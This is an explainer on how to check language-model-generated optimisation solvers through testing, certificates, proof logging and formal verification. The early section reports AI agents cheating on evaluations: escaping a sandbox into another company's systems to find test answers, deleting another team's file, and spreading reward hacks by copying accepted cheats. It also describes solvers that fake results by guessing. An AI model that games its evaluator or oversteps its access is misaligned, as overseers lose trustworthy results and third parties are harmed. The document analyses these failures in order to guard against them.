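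Testing on held-out instances exposes a program that has memorised the answers to its training instances, but it does not expose a flaw in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a transmission limit, a program that violates the limit can pass on both the training and held-out instances. Only a check that does not share the flaw can expose it, such as a separately written checker or a measurement of the real system. Google had such a measurement for its data centre rule, and the results after the rollout agreed with the simulator.

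A solver can also pass its tests because the answers leaked. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an AI agent solves a test with information it was not supposed to have. In code evolution, this could happen if the evaluator stored the best known schedules where candidate programs could read them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

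Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures in the table come from the tracker, some directly and some as reported by InternetUA.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
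| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates come from ordinary agent tasks and a broad definition of cheating, so they do not measure how often a generated solver exploits its evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts crossing boundaries as cheating, as well as tampering with the scorer. For example, one agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

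Even a low rate of cheating could matter in a loop that samples thousands of programs. If a model tried to cheat in 0.8% of samples, 1,000 samples would contain about eight attempts. Most might fail, but one that worked could get the highest score in the pool, and the loop would then use it as an example for later programs.

Some evidence suggests that examples of this kind spread cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating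 rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen no submissions.

Vaid studied teams of agents rather than code evolution, but FunSearch and its successors also show the model earlier programs that scored well. An engineer who discovers an exploit should therefore repair the evaluator and clear the database of every program that uses the exploit, because a warning in the prompt may not be enough.

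### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the evaluator has no flaws and the test instances are a fair sample of those in service. Testing can then put an upper limit on the failure rate, though only a loose one unless there are very many tests. If a program fails with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

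$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing $n$ such runs in a row would be less than 5%.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at one run a day |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | about 1 in 12 | 5 weeks |
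| 365 | about 1 in 120 | 1 year |
| 3,650 | about 1 in 1,200 | 10 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 820 years |

The first row applies to the house configuration programs of Semmelrock and colleagues, which solved all 36 test instances. Even if those instances had been a random sample of future ones, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 8%. A full year of faultless daily plans for a power grid would not rule out an average of one failure every four months.

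With even one failure in $n$ runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 474,000 runs, or 1,300 years of daily plans. That calculation assumes that nobody changes the program. If engineers repair the fault, the old runs are no longer direct evidence about the new program.

Code evolution creates a further difficulty because it selects programs that pass their tests. If 1,000 candidates each fail on 1% of instances, about 49 of them would pass all 300 tests by luck. An engineer who picked one of these and applied the formula to the same 300 tests would be treating luck as evidence. The formula is valid only for runs on fresh instances after the engineer has chosen the program. If the program fails those runs and evolution resumes, the next candidate needs another fresh set.

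Simulation can supply enough test instances. Semmelrock and colleagues' best program for combined configuration took 0.12 seconds per instance and the checker took another 0.1, so one computer could test 300,000 instances in less than a day. Testing for excessive cost takes longer, because each instance also needs an optimum or a lower bound for comparison. If that took ten minutes per instance, one computer would need nearly six years, and 100 computers would need about three weeks.

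Simulated test instances must resemble future ones, which is hard to ensure. A thousand small variations on one mild spring day contain much less information than a thousand different days. Live runs are not independent either. A data centre scheduler builds up a long record of decisions much faster than a grid operator who plans once a day, but decisions made in the same minute share much the same conditions.

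Replayed cases probably resemble future ones least in emergencies. Emergencies are rare, so the archive contains few of them. Operators often change equipment or procedures afterwards, which makes the old cases less relevant. The next emergency may also combine failures that have never occurred together. In a grid with 1,000 important components, two can fail at once in 499,500 ways and three in about 166 million ways, and each combination could occur at many levels of demand.

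A program can have a low overall failure rate and still be useless in emergencies. Suppose emergencies happen on one day in a thousand and the program fails in every one. Its overall failure rate is only 0.1%, and it has a 69% chance of completing its first year without a failure. It would have to run for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, to have a 95% chance of failing at least once.

Engineers can improve on this by testing emergencies separately. If they simulate 3,000 different emergencies and the program handles all of them, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate in emergencies of the kinds they simulated, but no limit for kinds they left out.

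## How can each answer be checked?

An operator can check each answer from a generated solver without knowing whether the program is correct in general. Checking that a plan satisfies every constraint is usually quick. To check that no much cheaper plan exists, or that no plan exists at all, the operator needs a certificate, which is data that lets a checker confirm the claim. The certificate is delivered with the answer and is sometimes enormous.

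| Claim about one run | What the solver has to deliver | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| This plan is feasible | The plan | Tests every constraint |
| This plan is within a stated gap of the optimum | The plan and a certificate for a lower bound | Tests the plan, then confirms the bound |
| No feasible plan exists | A certificate of infeasibility | Confirms every step of the argument |

Most generated heuristics deliver only a plan, so on their own they support only the claim in the top row.

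### Feasibility

One plan from the first section meets a demand of 100 MW by running unit A at 80 MW and unit B at 20 MW. A checker adds up the outputs, compares the sum with the demand, and confirms that each output is within its unit's limits. It then calculates the cost from the input data and gets 3,500. The checker should ignore any total or cost that the solver reports, because a fault that made the plan wrong may have made those figures wrong too.

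Real plans need more arithmetic of the same kind. A plan for 1,000 generators over 48 hours contains 48,000 outputs, and ten constraints on each would require about half a million comparisons, which a computer can do in well under a second. A network of 10,000 lines adds 480,000 power flows to check. If the plan also has to survive the loss of any single line, the checker must compare up to 4.8 billion flows with their limits, which takes longer but still involves no search.

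A specification used only for checking can also be simpler than one for an exact solver. Semmelrock and colleagues point out that it doesn't need the extra constraints that speed up a search, and their checks took only seconds.

A checker can't detect violations of a constraint that is missing from its own specification, which is a particular risk if the same language model wrote both the solver and the checker.

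### Why the other claims are harder

Computer scientists put a yes-or-no question in the class NP if every "yes" comes with evidence that a checker can confirm quickly. "Is there a plan that costs at most 3,500?" is such a question, because the plan itself is the evidence.

The question "Is it true that every plan costs at least 3,500?" belongs to coNP, the counterpart of NP. A "no" is quick to check, because one cheaper plan proves it. For a "yes", nobody knows a kind of evidence that is always short, and most researchers believe none exists. Claims of optimality and infeasibility both have this form.

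This describes the worst case, but many practical instances have short certificates, such as the one for the three power stations.

### A lower bound from a price

Suppose the operator pays every unit 35 per MWh, and each unit decides for itself whether to run:

| Unit | Best choice at a price of 35 | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Run at 80 MW | 80 × (35 − 20) − 1,000 = 200 |
| B | Run at 60 MW, or stay off | 60 × (35 − 30) − 300 = 0 |
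| C | Stay off, since each MWh costs it 50 | 0 |

In any feasible schedule the outputs add up to 100 MW, so the operator pays 3,500. That payment equals the units' costs plus their profits. The profits total at most 200, which is what the units would earn if each made its most profitable choice. Every feasible schedule therefore costs at least 3,500 − 200 = 3,300.

In symbols, for any price $\lambda$,

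$$\text{cost of any feasible schedule} \;\ge\; \lambda D - \sum_i \pi_i(\lambda)$$

where $D$ is the demand and $\pi_i(\lambda)$ is the most that unit $i$ could earn at that price, or zero if it would do better to stay off.

The certificate is a single number, the price of 35. A checker can calculate the three profits from it and confirm that the 3,500 plan is within 200 of the optimum. This check doesn't depend on the solver being correct or on how the price was chosen. A badly chosen price weakens the bound but never makes it false. At a price of 30 the bound is 3,000, and at 40 it is 3,100.

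Over 24 hours, the certificate contains a price for each hour, plus prices for constraints such as reserve requirements. The checker still treats each unit separately, finding its most profitable on/off pattern for the day. This takes more work than for a single hour, but the total work grows in proportion to the number of units instead of doubling with each added unit.

### From a gap of 200 to a proof of optimality

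No single price gives a better bound than 3,300. An exact solver gets the same figure when it drops the condition that units must be fully on or off, because it can then run A fully and switch B one-third on. Closing the remaining gap requires a certificate that accounts for the on/off choices.

With three units it can simply list all eight combinations, as the first section did, which proves that 3,500 is optimal.

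A list is hopeless for 2^72 combinations, but a certificate can cover many combinations at once by giving each group its own price:

| Group of schedules | Price | Lower bound for the group |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 52 | 4,180 |
| A on, B off | 52 | 3,640 |
| A on, B on | 30 | 3,500 |

Every schedule falls into one of these groups, and no group contains a schedule that costs less than 3,500. In the bottom row, for example, A and B have to run even at a loss. At a price of 30, A loses at least 200 and B loses 300, so the lower bound is 3,000 + 500 = 3,500.

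This is essentially a record of an exact solver's search. Its length depends on how many groups the solver needed, which can be millions on hard instances.

### When no plan exists

If demand is 200 MW, the certificate of infeasibility is one line of addition, because the three units can produce only 190 MW together. A demand of 5 MW is also impossible, but its certificate has to split the problem into two cases. If every unit is off, output is zero, and if any unit is on, output is at least 10 MW.

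In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use simple counting arguments of this kind to test whether a calculation can fit onto a quantum chip. One test proves an instance impossible if it needs more of the chip's basic units than the chip has. An instance that passes the tests may still be impossible, so it goes on to an exact solver. When the usual heuristic for this problem fails to find a fit, that doesn't prove that none exists.

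A language model's direct answer is no substitute for a certificate. In the same study, GPT-5.2-Reasoning, now an old model, correctly judged every impossible instance but only 55% of the possible ones.

Even the organisers of contests between expert-written solvers cannot verify every answer. According to the results page for the Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a contest category for problems with on/off variables, the organisers can guarantee only the answers that come with a solution. When a solver reports that no solution exists, they check only that no other solver found one.

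### Proof logging

A solver can write the certificate as it works by recording each conclusion in a file. Researchers call this proof logging. The file format depends on the kind of problem.

**DRAT** is a standard format for SAT solvers, which work on logical formulas. Suppose demand is 100 MW, so at least two of the three units have to run, but only one start-up crew is on duty, so at most one can. As logic, the demand becomes "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C". The crew limit becomes "not both A and B", "not both A and C" and "not both B and C". The proof that these six statements conflict has two lines:

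1. *A is on.* The checker tests this by supposing that A is off. "A or B" then forces B on and "A or C" forces C on, which breaks "not both B and C".
2. *Contradiction.* With A on, the crew limit forces B and C off, which breaks "B or C".

The checker only follows forced consequences, without guessing. Real proofs can be many millions of lines long. The format lets the solver delete statements it no longer needs, which reduces the checker's work. It also lets the solver add certain statements that don't follow from the earlier ones but can't make a solvable formula unsolvable.

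**VeriPB** works with weighted sums of on/off variables, known as pseudo-Boolean constraints. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 when the units are on, the capacity constraint is

$$80a + 60b + 50c \ge 100$$

Dividing by 80 and rounding every number up gives $a+b+c \ge 2$. The crew limit is $a+b+c \le 1$, and together the two inequalities give the contradiction $2 \le 1$. This proof starts from the capacities, so nobody has to translate them into "A or B" first. To prove that a plan is optimal, the solver adds the constraint that the cost is lower than the plan's and derives a contradiction.

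The proof format can determine whether a short proof exists. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) notes that the method behind most SAT solvers can need exponentially long proofs for constraints on whether a count is odd or even, though ordinary algebra settles them quickly. Slides from the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) make a similar point about proving that items can't each have their own slot when there are more items than slots. Steps like the division above make that proof easy.

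**VIPR** is a format for mixed-integer programs such as unit commitment. These programs include quantities that can take any value in a range, such as a station's output, whereas VeriPB handles only whole numbers. A VIPR file derives new constraints by scaling earlier ones by stated multipliers and adding them, by rounding, and by combining two cases such as "A on" and "A off". The multipliers serve the same purpose as the prices above.

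The solver needs an exact mode to produce such a file reliably, because ordinary solvers calculate with rounded numbers. SCIP, an open-source solver, has one. Exact arithmetic is slower and may not be worth the wait for checking costs, since a rounding error of one part in a million on a 10-million-dollar day is 10 dollars. It matters more for checking infeasibility, because when demand almost equals the available capacity, a tiny error can make a feasible problem appear infeasible.

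In all three formats the checker starts from the original constraints, so it catches a fault that can't be found by testing plans. An earlier section described a model that added a false rule that at most two of the three units ever run. This made a demand of 150 MW look impossible to meet. Any proof that it was impossible would have to use the false rule, and the checker would reject the proof because that rule isn't among the operator's constraints and doesn't follow from them.

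### Who checks the checker?

A checker is much smaller than a solver, which makes it practical to formally verify the checker. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* rules list several formally verified checkers, including cake_lpr, GRAT and CakePB. Each has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the claim is true.

Checking usually takes two steps. An ordinary program, called an elaborator, first fills in details that the solver left out, such as which earlier statements each line relies on. The verified checker then tests the completed proof. A bug in the elaborator can make the checker reject a good proof but not accept a bad one.

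Green and colleagues found both kinds of fault. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write SAT solvers from scratch for 189 families of formulas, such as those from one type of circuit. As a stress test, they also ran the best solver for each family on all the other families. The checkers rejected answers in only seven pairings of a solver with an unfamiliar family. In six of these, the solver was right and the fault lay in an elaborator called dpr-trim, which mishandled statements containing the same variable twice.

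The seventh was a real bug. A solver for circuit-routing problems read its input in pieces of 64 KiB, and if a minus sign fell at the end of a piece, the program lost it. "B is off" then became "B is on". This happened only when an unusually long line had a minus sign at that point, so ordinary tests would probably never have found the bug. The proof check caught it the first time it led to a wrong answer.

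### What certificates cost

Several teams in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition each entered their human-written solver both with and without proof logging, so the results show how much logging reduces performance. The main optimisation category had 585 instances, and each single-core solver had one hour per instance. The table shows how many instances each solver finished, by proving either optimality or infeasibility.

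| Solver | Finished without logging | Finished with logging | Certificate confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| roundingsat-opt | 321 | 318 | 317 |
| roundingsat-satsuma-opt | 322 | 319 | 308 |
| roundingsat-ihs | 283 | 283 | 281 |
| Exact | 311 | 297 | 262 |
| HitPBO | 308 | 248 | 234 |

Logging proofs barely changed the number of instances that the three versions of RoundingSat finished. HitPBO finished a fifth fewer with logging, though its two versions may differ in other ways. A certificate can go unconfirmed even when the answer is right, because the proof may have exceeded the organisers' limits of 100 GB per proof and five hours to check it.

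Certificates also limit the choice of solver. The category's winner, Local-PB, finished 369 instances but produced no certificates, so an operator who required them would have had to use a solver that finished 52 fewer. The solvers wrote more than 5 TB of proofs, of which 700 GB were for finished answers. The organisers had to write a file system to compress the proofs as they arrived, and it took up 3 of the 16 job slots on each machine.

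Green and colleagues give the best figures for generated solvers. Each of their solvers cost about 37 dollars to produce. For each family of formulas, they compared the generated solver with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on the training formulas. On new formulas, the generated solvers scored on average 12 times better on a measure that combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas. When both sides' scores included checking time, the average advantage fell to 5 times, and in some cases it reversed. On one family, a generated solver went from 917 times better than its rival to nearly 4 times worse, because it had found a quick way to write a proof that took very long to check. The score used to evolve a solver that must deliver certificates should therefore include checking time.

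Checking can also run alongside the solver, which avoids storing a huge file. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safe" version of a parallel solver that does this. It also confirms the final verdict separately, in case a fault in the program's output printed "satisfiable" for an unsolvable formula. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a news post from the research group behind the solver, reports that the safe version did significantly worse overall than the fast one, which won the competition's parallel track. The two versions also use different solvers internally, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

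Certificates are harder for language models to write than solvers. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent build a solver for a richer kind of logical formula, with no human-written code. The result solved nearly as many benchmarks as mature solvers. Proof generation was the hardest part to build. It took significant human guidance and still fails on a number of problems. These failures are safe because the checker rejects the proof and the answer stays uncertified, but they leave the operator with fewer usable answers.

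Other generated solvers are checked only by testing. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes CoreForge, an optimiser of more than 25,000 lines that language models wrote from about 30 research papers. Its developers didn't inspect the code by hand. Random tests exposed faults during development, and the finished versions gave no wrong answers on random tests or on 417 benchmark instances with known optima. These results are encouraging, but they are the kind of evidence described in the previous section and reveal little about rare faults. A certificate for each answer would make such faults much less dangerous.

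### SATLUTION

SATLUTION, the system in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, shows how certificates can guide code evolution as well as protect users. It evolves whole SAT solvers, with tens of thousands of lines across hundreds of files, so nobody could realistically review each version by hand. Every new version had to pass two rounds of checks before the system measured its speed:

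1. The code had to compile and give correct answers on 115 simple formulas without crashing.
2. The solver then ran on a larger set of formulas with known answers. If it reported a solution, the system tested that solution. If it reported that none existed, it had to supply a DRAT proof, which a separate checker examined.

A version that failed went back to the language model with a description of the fault. Over 70 rounds, 11 versions crashed on some formulas and 4 gave wrong answers or invalid proofs. No version that passed both rounds of checks gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

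The checks worked together with written rules, including one that forbade the solver to guess. In an early trial without the rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed and another 8 produced much slower solvers. Some versions were meant to save time by predicting that a formula had a solution instead of finding one. A loop that rewarded only speed and plausible output might have kept those versions.

The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas from the 2025 SAT Competition, although they had evolved only on the 2024 set. The official winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. These numbers come from the researchers' own runs. In the competition itself, which used different hardware, the winner and runner-up solved 327 and 321. The paper describes the 2025 winners as human-designed, but Green and colleagues report that language models created the champion, AE-Kissat-MAB, by improving an existing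 solver.

A search found no 2026 competition result for SATLUTION. SAtRes reports that the solver satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track that year with 276 formulas. That number isn't comparable with 347 because the formulas change every year. Green and colleagues say that a solver they assembled from over a hundred generated ones won the "SAT track", presumably the ranking on formulas that have a solution.

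The SAT Competition now has separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, according to its *Competition Tracks* page. These solvers follow the same rules as other entries, so in the main track they must provide a certificate for every answer.

### Pairing a generated heuristic with a bounding solver

A heuristic that can't write certificates can still be useful if another program supplies the lower bound. The heuristic delivers a plan, and the checker tests it and calculates its cost $U$. Meanwhile, a separate bounding solver works on the same instance and delivers prices, from which the checker calculates a bound $L$. Whatever the true optimum $z^*$ is,

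$$\frac{U - z^*}{z^*} \;\le\; \frac{U - L}{L}$$

With the price of 35 and the bound of 3,300, two plans for the three power stations would compare like this:

| Plan | Cost | Gap the pair can prove | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C, from the start-cost heuristic | 4,200 | at most 27.3% | 20% |
| A and B | 3,500 | at most 6.1% | 0% |

An operator who accepted gaps of up to 10% would reject the first plan and use the second. An operator who required a gap of at most 0.1%, as grid operators often do, would reject even the optimal plan, because the bound is too weak to show that the plan is that close to optimal.

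Answers for large grids are easier to check because each generator is a small part of the whole. In the 96-generator test cases of Eldridge and colleagues, costs averaged 0.28% above those of the problem with fractional on/off decisions. A bound from that problem could therefore have certified a gap of about 0.3% without any splitting into cases. Certifying a gap of 0.1% would take some of the search that the heuristic was supposed to avoid.

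The operator doesn't have to trust the bounding solver either, as long as it outputs prices and not just a bound. It could even reuse old prices. If demand rises to 110 MW, the old price of 35 gives a bound of 35 × 110 − 200 = 3,650, and the optimum is 3,800. A language model could write a program that guesses good prices quickly, and a bad guess would only make the proven gap larger. Commercial solvers normally output only the bound, so the operator has to trust them.

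The two programs can also be combined. CoreForge, for example, first finds a reasonable answer with a quick local search and passes that answer's cost to exact solvers, which look only for cheaper answers. If a faulty heuristic reported a cost of 3,400 for the three units, an exact solver would find nothing cheaper and might report 3,400 as the optimum, when the true minimum cost is 3,500. The checker should therefore test the plan before its cost reaches the exact solver.

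Even a pair that works well leaves several things uncertified. If the proven gap is large, the operator can't tell whether the plan is poor or the bound is weak. If the heuristic finds no plan, a lower bound on cost doesn't show that none exists, so proving that requires a separate certificate. A small gap today doesn't guarantee a small gap on tomorrow's instance. Both programs also use the same data and constraints, so if the file lists unit A's limit as 90 MW instead of 80, the checker will approve a plan that the station can't carry out.

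### What a checker can't do

A checker can reject a bad plan, but it can't supply a good one. If a generated solver delivers an infeasible schedule with one minute left of a 15-minute window, a one-second check prevents a mistake but leaves the operator with less than a minute and no schedule. (A later section covers what should happen after a rejection.)

The deadline also affects which claims are worth checking before anyone acts. A feasibility check is fast enough to run on every plan. The operator can often leave the proof of the gap to be checked overnight, because a plan that is 2% too expensive costs money but doesn't overload a line. An infeasibility claim is harder to handle because the operator may need to act on it within minutes, possibly by cutting off customers, while its certificate may take hours to check.

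## Can the solver program itself be proved correct?

Engineers can prove that some claims about a solver hold for every input it may receive, and language models now write many of the proofs. Engineers can realistically prove that a short heuristic always stops and never returns an infeasible plan. They usually can't realistically prove that it always finds a plan or that its plans are never far from optimal, often because those claims are false. A proof covers only the claims in the specification, so as proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining difficulty lies in getting the specification right.

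### What a proof could cover

People can mean at least five things when they call a solver correct. The table shows how realistic it is to prove each for three kinds of program. A greedy rule builds a plan step by step and never revises a choice. A bounded search can go back and try alternatives, but it stops after a fixed amount of work.

| Claim, for every permitted input | Greedy rule | Bounded search | Exact solver |
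|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan it returns is feasible | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic for a simple solver, laborious for a fast one |
| It always stops | Easy | Easy | Realistic |
| It finds a plan whenever one exists | Only if the problem has a helpful structure | Usually false | Realistic |
| Its optimality gap stays under a limit | Only for some well-studied problems | Only for some well-studied problems | Realistic, with a limit of zero |
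| It finishes on time | Realistic | Realistic | Usually false on hard instances |

A proof about running time normally gives an upper bound on the number of steps a program takes, and converting steps into seconds requires a model of the hardware. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker that runs inside an operating system's kernel, with proofs of both its correctness and its running time. Together these proofs are fourteen times the size of the checker.

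Feasibility is the easiest guarantee to get. The program can run a checker on its own plan and return "no plan found" if the plan fails, so engineers only have to prove the checker correct. A program that always returned "no plan found" would also meet this guarantee, so engineers would still have to test how often the program finds a plan.

Semmelrock and colleagues left proofs about whole programs to future work, but their descriptions suggest what such proofs could cover. From reading the code, they conclude that their best house configuration program produces a correct configuration whenever there are enough cabinets and rooms. That claim looks like a good candidate for a proof. No such proof is possible for their best combined configuration program, because it failed to solve some solvable instances.

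### A proof attempt that finds a fault

The start-cost heuristic for the three power station units shows how a proof attempt works. Suppose unit B now runs either at 60 MW or not at all, while A still produces 40 to 80 MW and C still produces 10 to 50 MW.

The specification has two parts. The precondition covers what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition covers what must be true of its answer. With $m_i$ and $M_i$ for a unit's minimum and maximum output and $D$ for the demand, the precondition is that $0 \le m_i \le M_i$ for every unit and that some set of units $T$ can meet the demand:

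$$\sum_{i\in T} m_i \;\le\; D \;\le\; \sum_{i\in T} M_i$$

The postcondition is that the set $S$ that the program starts can meet it too:

$$\sum_{i\in S} m_i \;\le\; D \;\le\; \sum_{i\in S} M_i$$

If both inequalities hold, the program can set the outputs to add up to exactly $D$. For each demand from 10 to 190 MW, some set of these three units can meet it, so the program has to handle every demand in that range.

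The program starts C, then B, then A, and stops as soon as their combined maximum reaches the demand. To prove something about a loop like this, engineers need a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. A natural invariant here is that the program's running total equals the combined maximum of the units it has started. When the loop ends with a total of at least $D$, the right-hand inequality follows.

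The left-hand inequality doesn't follow, because the program doesn't check the minimum outputs. The proof can't continue until the engineer works out whether a set of units could have a combined minimum above the demand. This happens when the demand is 55 MW. C can produce only 50 MW, so the program adds B and stops, but B and C together produce at least 70 MW. A alone could have met the demand for 2,100.

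| Demand | Units started | What they can produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 MW | C | 10 to 50 MW | Feasible |
| Above 50 and below 70 MW | C and B | 70 to 110 MW | Infeasible |
| 70 to 110 MW | C and B | 70 to 110 MW | Feasible |
| Above 110 and up to 190 MW | C, B and A | 110 to 190 MW | Feasible |

A million tests at demands of 70 MW or more would all pass. If the test data came from busy weekdays, the fault might first appear on a night with low demand.

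One remedy is to narrow the precondition. It would require that the demand be at least the first unit's minimum, and that whenever the program adds a unit, the new combined minimum be no higher than the old combined maximum. The program adds a unit only when the old maximum is below the demand, so the new minimum must be below the demand too, which gives the missing invariant. B's original range of 20 to 60 MW satisfies the condition, so the proof works for the original units. Adding the changed B to C raises the combined minimum to 70 MW, above the old maximum of 50 MW, so the operator would know that the guarantee doesn't apply.

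The other remedy is to make the program skip any unit that would push the combined minimum above the demand, and report failure if it runs out of units. At 55 MW, the changed program starts C, skips B and adds A. That plan is feasible but costs 2,500, 19% more than the optimum.

Engineers can prove that the repaired program never returns an infeasible plan for any set of units, but not that it always finds a feasible plan when one exists. Suppose three units run only at fixed outputs of 60, 50 and 50 MW, the 60 MW unit is the cheapest to start, and demand is 100 MW. The program starts the 60 MW unit, skips the others and returns no plan, although the two 50 MW units would meet demand exactly. No known method decides quickly in every case whether fixed outputs can add up to an exact demand, so another greedy rule is unlikely to fix this problem in general.

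### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust. In both, the programmer writes the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code. The tool turns each step of the correctness argument into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver, usually Z3. The tool accepts the program if the solver finds that no input can break any step. Otherwise, it typically returns a generic counterexample or times out, according to *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026). After a timeout, the engineer can't tell whether the claim is false or the solver just needs a hint.

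Lean is a proof assistant. A person or a language model writes out the proof, often with the help of automated tools, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This usually takes more work than relying on a solver such as Z3, but there is less software to trust. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that Z3 is large and has had dozens of bugs that could make it accept a false claim. Philipp's system of AI agents reduces this risk by producing verified checkers for Z3's answers. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages.

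Proofs about real code also have to deal with details that the 55 MW example left out, such as numbers too large for the computer's format. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 67-line Rust program that sorts the even and odd positions of a list separately. It took 336 lines of Lean to prove that the program always finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length, and the theorem doesn't cover whether the result is sorted.

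Semmelrock and colleagues' programs are in Python, which none of the three tools verifies directly. Engineers would first have to rewrite the programs, or have a language model do it, and then deploy the version they verified.

### How often language models succeed

Language models have become much better at these proofs in 2026. Ganguly and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 a set of Lean tools and let it delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself. The model settled every task on two established benchmarks, so they built a harder one, AEGIS, from competitive programming problems. The table includes two other recent results. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used the verifier's feedback to train a model, which raised its score on DafnyBench from 66.1% to 93.5%. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole software projects.

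| Benchmark | Task | Success rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Prove or refute 189 claims about small programs in Lean | 100% | October 2026 |
| AlgoVeri | Prove or refute 77 claims about classical algorithms in Lean | 100% | October 2026 |
| DafnyBench | Complete Dafny programs so that the verifier accepts them | 93.5% | October 2026 |
| AEGIS | Prove 2,000 claims about Rust programs translated into Lean | 52.7% | October 2026 |
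| Vero | Write and fully verify 43 multi-file projects in Lean | 63% | August 2026 |

AlgoVeri had looked much harder in February, when Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of its tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The model had to write the program as well as the proof and got no credit for refuting a claim, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 100%. The benchmark is relevant to infrastructure because it includes shortest-path and maximum-flow algorithms, which are closely related to routing problems.

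Longer programs are still difficult to prove correct. On AEGIS, the success rate fell from 66.7% for claims about easy problems to 37.6% for hard ones. In one case, the prover couldn't show within 30 minutes that a 66-line merge sort, a textbook algorithm, always finishes without an error. On Vero, the best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were too hard for all of the agents. The hardest claims concerned several parts of a project at once, as a claim about a complete grid scheduler probably would.

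A verified program can also be too slow to use. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When its developers translated those programs into Python and ran the original tests, only six passed, while 44 exceeded the time limit and two ran out of memory. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy a specification with an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. An operator with a 15-minute deadline should therefore include speed in the specification or test it separately.

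### What existing proofs have cost

Researchers have verified several complete solvers, though mostly simple ones. *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (2026) covers an exact method for solving logical formulas that tries a value, follows the consequences and backtracks. The definitions and the proofs of correctness, completeness and termination take 3,555 lines. The proofs apply to an abstract model of the search, not to a fast program. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) lists an earlier verified solver that also learns from its failed attempts.

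*Linear Programming in Isabelle/HOL* (Parsert, 2024) presents a verified solver for linear programs, the easier problems that remain when an exact solver drops the requirement that each generator be either on or off. A verified solver could supply trusted lower bounds for unit commitment if it were fast enough.

Speed has been the main obstacle to proving solvers correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reported that verified solvers were still far slower than hand-optimised ones, because the optimisations use low-level code that is extremely difficult to verify. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) still recommends producing a certificate for each answer rather than proving the whole solver correct.

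Greedy schedulers are a more practical target. *Deductive Verification for Earliest Deadline First Scheduler Implementations* (2026) verified schedulers that always run the task with the nearest deadline in RTEMS and FreeRTOS, two operating systems for embedded devices. The researchers used the same three correctness properties for both systems, but FreeRTOS took more work because its scheduling code was harder to separate from its list handling.

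Verified systems software gives some idea of the effort needed to prove larger programs correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives figures for seL4, an operating system kernel that includes a scheduler, and for the compiler CompCert. *SafeJIT* (2026) concerns a program that translates code at run time.

| System | Lines of program | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | about 6,000 | about 32,000 | 5 to 1 |
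| seL4 | 8,700 | about 165,000 | 19 to 1 |
| SafeJIT | 6,500 | about 485,000 | 75 to 1 |

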